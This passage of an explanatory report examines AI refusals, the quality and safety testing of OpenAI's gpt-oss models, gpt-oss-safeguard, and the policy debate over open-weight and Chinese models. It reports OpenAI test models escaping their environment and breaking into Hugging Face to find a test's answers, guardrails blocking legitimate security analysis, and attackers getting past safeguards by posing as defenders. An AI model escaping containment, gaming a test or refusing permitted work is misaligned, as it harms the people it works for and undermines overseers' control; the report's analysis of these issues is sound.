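Many of the harshest reviews were about problems other than refusals. Users found that the models knew little outside science and programming, invented facts, and put equations into poems. "This is what happens when you benchmarkmax," wrote Teknium, a co-founder of the rival developer Nous Research, about one of the poems.

Others were impressed. *OpenAI's new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good* (Willison, 2025) describes running the smaller model on a Mac, where it produced a playable version of *Space Invaders* after about eleven seconds of reasoning. A programmer called Taelin found the larger model faster, cheaper and "definitely smarter" than the leading open models from China. OpenAI reported that the larger model nearly matched o3, a much more expensive model, on a test of realistic conversations about health. Excessive caution would obviously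 hurt a model's answers on that subject, so a general claim that safety training ruined the models is hard to defend.

However, their general knowledge really is poor. OpenAI tested the models without web access on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions. The smaller model answered 6.7% correctly and the larger one 16.8%, compared with 23.4% for o4-mini.

Refusals did not cause these scores. OpenAI also published the share of questions that each model got wrong, which was 91.4% for gpt-oss-20b. Counting its correct answers as well, the model left only about 2% of the questions unanswered. An overly cautious model would have declined many of the questions it could not answer, but gpt-oss-20b nearly always guessed, which means it is not cautious enough on questions of fact.

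OpenAI's explanation is that small models can store fewer facts. Size is surely part of the cause, as the gap between the two gpt-oss models suggests. But a user called phil111 pointed out that Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 24B, which are only slightly larger than gpt-oss-20b, score between 10% and 12%. The comparison is a little unfair to gpt-oss-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time to save computing power. Even so, people looked for another cause, and several blamed the training data.

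In *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5*, Goedecke, who works on AI at GitHub, compared gpt-oss with Phi, a family of Microsoft models trained on textbooks and on "synthetic" text written by other AI models. Synthetic text lets a developer prepare a model for the kinds of problem that appear in benchmarks, and Phi models usually did better on tests than in practice. For safety, the developer can also leave out anything nasty and include plenty of polite refusals. Goedecke suspected that OpenAI wanted to avoid a scandal over a model it could never withdraw.

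Part of this openly stated guess has some support. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the work on Phi, moved to OpenAI in 2024, and OpenAI lists Bubeck as a contributor to gpt-oss. But that does not show what data the models were trained on. OpenAI has described the data only as trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of mostly English text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. The emphasis on science and coding could by itself make a model good at mathematics and bad at questions about films.

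Even if the data was largely synthetic, OpenAI may have had reasons other than safety. A researcher known as kalomaze thought the company "probably wanted to avoid copyright issues", which would also fit the model's caution with lyrics. phil111 accused OpenAI of stripping out popular knowledge to protect ChatGPT from a free competitor. None of these commenters offered evidence from inside the company.

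The biology filter is the only safety measure OpenAI is known to have used to remove knowledge, and it does not explain well why gpt-oss lacks knowledge of pop music. OpenAI built the filter for GPT-4o, and phil111 noted that the company's closed models have far more knowledge of popular subjects than gpt-oss does. OpenAI may have done broader filtering that it did not describe, but critics would need to show that it did.

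Some bad results arose because many people used gpt-oss through companies that host open models, and some of those companies had set it up badly. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) discusses tests in which the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave gpt-oss-120b the same mathematics competition through different hosts. The model typically scored 93.3% through most of them but 80% through Microsoft's Azure. A Microsoft engineer confirmed that Azure had been running old software that ignored the setting for how long the model should reason. After the fix, Azure's score rose to 93.3%. The lowest score, 36.7%, came from a company that specializes in compressed models, so its customers were probably using an altered copy.

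Faulty hosting is thus the best-documented explanation for some of the disappointment. However, Artificial Analysis tested mathematics, not refusals, and outside hosts cannot explain the SimpleQA results because OpenAI ran that test itself.

### Whether the safety was for show

People who think OpenAI's safety work was mainly for show can point to the song lyrics. Publishers and authors were already suing AI companies over copyright, and a rule against naming a song doesn't protect anyone's health or safety. The rules on sexual content may also come partly from fear of embarrassment. But a company can have some rules that protect its reputation and still take major dangers seriously.

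OpenAI did more about serious dangers than the critics' jokes suggest. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* that even a version of gpt-oss trained for misuse stayed below OpenAI's "High" risk threshold. Three outside parties reviewed the method at the company's request and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had called urgent, and explained why it had not followed the other three urgent ones.

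Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised the company for testing an altered version, seeking outside advice and publishing its response. His praise is somewhat more credible because he had earlier criticized OpenAI for dropping a promise to test all its most advanced models this rigorously. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, was also mostly satisfied with the biology tests, but saw about a 25% chance that people would later judge the larger model to have been High risk.

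This safety work had little advertising value for a chatbot, and OpenAI lost time in a competitive market because of the July delay. This is reasonable evidence that the company cared about the result, but it does not excuse the refusal to translate a novel, which came from a different part of the safety work.

### A model that reads the developer's rules

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that check text against a written policy supplied by a developer. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy, then reports its conclusion and reasoning. A video game forum could use it to find posts about cheating, and a shopping site could use it to find fake reviews. The developer decides what to do with the flagged content.

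Ordinary classifiers learn from thousands of labelled examples, not from the written policy, so changing the rules means training them again. A developer using gpt-oss-safeguard only has to edit the policy. However, the model is slow and expensive to run on large amounts of material, and a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate.

With gpt-oss-safeguard, people who resent OpenAI's rules can write their own for sorting text. This also avoids one likely source of invented rules, because the policy is in front of the model and need not come from memory. But OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) advises developers not to use the model as a chatbot and recommends the original gpt-oss models for that purpose.

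The gpt-oss models still have OpenAI's rules trained into them. A developer can place gpt-oss-safeguard in front of them to block more requests, but it cannot make them answer requests they refuse, so it would not help the user with the science-fiction novel. To help that user, OpenAI would have to release a chat model that takes its rules from the developer, as gpt-oss-safeguard does, and then anyone could give it a policy that allowed everything.

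## The argument over refusals and open-weight models

Many people who complain about refusals would not mind a chat model that anyone could set to allow everything. They think such models are already available, so a developer whose model refuses requests only drives users elsewhere. Their argument has four steps:

1. Refusals block legitimate work.
2. People can download capable models that don't refuse the same requests.
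3. Refusals therefore burden honest users and barely hinder malicious ones.
4. Developers should therefore drop them.

Critics most often support the first step with a break-in at Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts open models and datasets.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's servers. It used a malicious dataset to run code on a machine that processes datasets, collected credentials, and spread to several internal systems over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the security team wanted AI models to go through a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, reconstruct the timeline, and separate real damage from decoys. The team first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code. *OpenAI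 Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the online school DeepLearning.AI, names Claude Opus and Fable as the models the team tried.

The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), on its own machines. The team finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, without sending the attacker's data, or the credentials mentioned in it, to another company.

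Hugging Face did not know at first that the models that had attacked it were OpenAI's. According to the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had deliberately reduced their refusals for the test. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. This makes the case an awkward one to cite in favor of models without refusals. Normal refusals might not have prevented the attack, though, since nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face.

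David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, wrote on X that there was "no reason to limit American models" on tasks that Chinese models would perform. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) also quotes Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as saying that a company under attack can't have its tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads". In a later X post, Delangue called for more powerful models "without restrictions" for all defenders. This request goes further than the company's own disclosure, in which it said the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

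Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, quoted Sacks with approval. But in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Ng (2026) argues that models should still refuse clearly criminal requests and requests for detailed instructions for hurting people.

AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that OpenAI, when asked whether its safeguards hindered security work, pointed to a blog post announcing that Hugging Face had joined its "trusted access" programme. Anthropic did not immediately respond.

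The case is good evidence that cybersecurity guardrails can fail an honest user when the need is urgent. The work was plainly legitimate, and another model did it. Hugging Face is unlikely to have invented a story that drew attention to its own breach, even though it has a commercial interest in open models. It did not report how many requests the providers blocked or whether rewording them would have helped, so the case can't be used to calculate a false refusal rate. Nor does the case show how often models refuse to write fiction or answer medical questions, because different rules and filters govern those requests.

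Other security workers have had similar trouble with less at stake. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude about new configuration options in Git, a tool programmers use to track code changes. Anthropic's guardrails blocked the request.

### Some refusals are correct

A guardrail would be useless if it let through everyone who claimed to be a defender. AsiaOne notes that attackers in recent breaches tricked models into helping by presenting their work as defence. The commands in Hugging Face's log would look much the same if an attacker had pasted them in and asked how to improve them.

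Companies also face pressure to be strict. In June 2026, a month before Sacks complained, the Trump administration invoked export controls to stop Anthropic from distributing two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Forlini reports that the administration acted after hearing that someone had bypassed Fable's guardrails on cybersecurity. Nearly 150 security leaders, fearing that the decision would weaken American defences, signed an open letter asking the government to reverse it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Guardrails that are too weak are a bigger risk to a company in this position than ones that are too strong, because they can lose it its whole market rather than some of its customers.

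### What people can download

The second step of the argument is only partly true, because the best closed models can do things that open ones can't. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but found it well behind the leading American models at hacking. One test measures how far models get in building attacks on known flaws in software that runs inside the Chrome browser. Another consists of difficult hacking puzzles.

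| Model | Building attacks | Hacking puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI tested the closed models with their providers' separate safeguards switched off, so the table shows roughly what attackers would gain if those safeguards disappeared. GLM-5.2 was good enough to read Hugging Face's log, but an attacker may need more. On the attack-building test, the leading American models built complete exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, a later and stronger Chinese model, built none.

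This lead does not last long. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for models released during most of 2025. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare. By September, an American developer had reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites this finding in a joint report with the House's China committee.

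Guardrails on closed models can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by some months. The delay helps if defenders use the time well, but they can't do that if the same guardrails keep them from using the best models.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests CAISI gave it for help with hacking that stated a malicious or unauthorized purpose. It never refused in ten tasks that involved building an attack with no stated purpose. An American company that followed Sacks's advice and matched GLM-5.2 would relax its rules on ambiguous work but keep many of its refusals. Versions of open-weight models altered so that they no longer refuse also circulate online.

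### Whether refusals stop anyone

Refusals by American chatbots can't stop attackers from using open models, as some apparently have done. Several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions suffered breaches in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

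Many people who consider misusing a model are not very determined, and a refusal may be enough to make them give up. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) borrows a similar idea from research on censorship. The political scientist Margaret Roberts showed that making information slightly harder to get deters many readers, even when a persistent minority can still find it. Attackers may be more persistent than readers, so her finding supports the idea that refusals deter some misuse but doesn't show how much crime they prevent.

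Open-weight models can be inconvenient to download and run. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), which is far too many for an ordinary laptop. People without suitable machines can rent them or pay a company to run the model. Cost is less of an obstacle. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

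### Letting experts through

If refusals do more harm than good for security experts, a company can exempt those experts and keep the refusals for everyone else. OpenAI's trusted access programme works this way, and Helton says Anthropic introduced a Cyber Verification Program with Opus 4.7. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst quoted by AsiaOne, recommends such "controlled capability allocation" over the same refusals for all customers.

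The main weakness of this approach is that a business that has just discovered a break-in has no time to apply. OpenAI announced Hugging Face's admission only after the attack. The SANS Institute says, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is," and advises security teams to test a capable open-weight model before they need one. Vetting may also favour well-known companies over small ones, and Delangue objects to giving the best tools to "just a few selected" defenders. The approach also doesn't help a company that wants to keep its data on its own machines.

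Those are reasons to vet people early and keep an open model in reserve, but not to give everyone the strongest closed models without guardrails, which would also help unvetted attackers. Vetted access is still the better remedy for hosted models if companies can approve a wide range of honest users before an emergency.

### Who complains, and why

People who complain about refusals want different things, and evidence for one complaint often gives little support to another. Users who want fiction, jokes or sexual content object mainly to content restrictions. The person whose science-fiction chapter gpt-oss would not translate, for example, was not asking for malicious code. These users' complaint is the easiest to satisfy, since a developer can loosen its rules on fiction without changing those on weapons.

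Some people think models refuse to give certain political opinions more readily than others. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested whether models treat repressive and permissive governments differently. The board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found no significant difference in how often models refused to give opinions about the two kinds of government. However, the models were more likely to support permissive governments and to say that people should not protest against repressive ones. Political bias can therefore appear in a model's answers even when its refusals look balanced, and removing refusals would not fix it.

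Open-source advocates such as Ng and Delangue object to individual refusals, but they also believe that people should be able to run and change models without a company's permission. Ng also accuses part of the AI safety field of spreading fear to get regulators to restrict open models, which would benefit closed ones. The Hugging Face case can't support that claim about motive, because a guardrail that blocks a paying customer looks more like a mistake than a plan to win business.

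People worried about Chinese competition care about which country's models others use. Sacks wants American companies to loosen their guardrails so they keep their customers. The chairs of the two House committees have a similar worry but focus on restricting Chinese models and building American alternatives.

Some people who worry about catastrophic risks also dislike trivial refusals, because they fear that someone who sees a chatbot refuse a harmless joke will assume its rules on pathogens are equally foolish. The 2023 essay on safety-washing contains a related complaint, that companies call a model safe when they mean it is inoffensive. The fear is plausible, but it rests on a guess about how users react. If that guess is right, relaxing content restrictions could make severe-risk safeguards easier to defend.

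### Do Chinese models refuse less?

Chinese models seem to refuse less in cybersecurity and biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, published a commentary in August that calls the safeguards on Chinese models "consistently weak". CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 was more mixed, since the model resisted some known tricks for getting around its refusals.

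The pattern reverses on Chinese politics. Liu and colleagues asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organizing a petition. They set each request in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government. The table shows the share of English-language requests that the models refused.

| Models tested | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
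|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese model Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it refused and directed the user to official channels. The Chinese models were also especially unwilling to help people organize. Across all the settings, they refused 53.7% of requests to mobilize people in support of a government, compared with 23.6% of requests that merely expressed support. This resembles Chinese censorship of social media, which earlier research found targeted collective action more than criticism.

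These results don't show that Chinese models are stricter about every political request. Liu and colleagues compared political requests with equally harmful non-political ones and found no statistically reliable difference between the Chinese and American models, though they did not test GLM-5.2. Some of the refusals may also come from filters on a developer's own service, which would not affect a downloaded copy.

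Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, found a similar divide in older models. They asked 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the American ones at most 2.8%. Some answers were worse than refusals, such as one model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

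The language of the question matters too. In an earlier test of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI found that it matched about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the Chinese models often evaded political questions in Chinese without openly refusing them. The same Chinese model may therefore seem permissive to an English-speaking programmer but useless to a Chinese activist.

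A new model built from a Chinese one may not inherit this censorship. The American company CTGT trained a model on the output of a DeepSeek model, and the new model acknowledged the detention of Uyghurs, while the original had denied that there was evidence of the camps. Albergotti (2026) concludes in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that other guardrails may be just as easy to remove. However, CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not test general safety rules.

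### The case for limits on open models

A company that hosts a chatbot could notice a request like the ADL's test prompt about synagogues and gun shops, and ban the user. As UK AISI points out, a developer that has released its model's weights can't monitor or ban people who run their own copies, so the refusals trained into the model matter more in one respect. Some users will know how to remove those refusals, but they can still stop the rest.

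The main reason to want shared standards for open-weight releases is that a single cautious developer may achieve little if users can switch to a less cautious competitor. UK AISI suggests combining measures in training, safeguards, auditing and access, but acknowledges that no current approach guarantees safety. A standard would bind only the developers who accepted it, and one capable model from outside the group could undo much of its benefit. It would do more good by covering the most dangerous abilities, on which governments might agree, than by defining what counts as offensive.

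On 20 November 2026, the House chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published their report on the use of Chinese open-weight models at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) says the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The chairs compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at public expense. They fear that AI models will be even harder to trace, because people can rename them and build them into other products.

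Their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want the United States to build its own open-weight models. Many open-source advocates would likewise welcome an American model that companies could run themselves. *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), in which the House Select Committee on China announced the findings, describes concern that companies must choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

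The report gives good reasons to worry about dependence on Chinese suppliers. It also warns that people can cheaply strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model because the weights are public, but the same would be true of an American model if its weights were published. Criminals could also still get Chinese models even if American companies stopped using them.

The proposed restrictions could also leave some defenders worse off. If an operator of critical infrastructure suffered an attack like the one on Hugging Face, it might not be allowed to use GLM-5.2. It would then need either prior approval to use a closed model for the work or an American open-weight model good enough to replace GLM-5.2.
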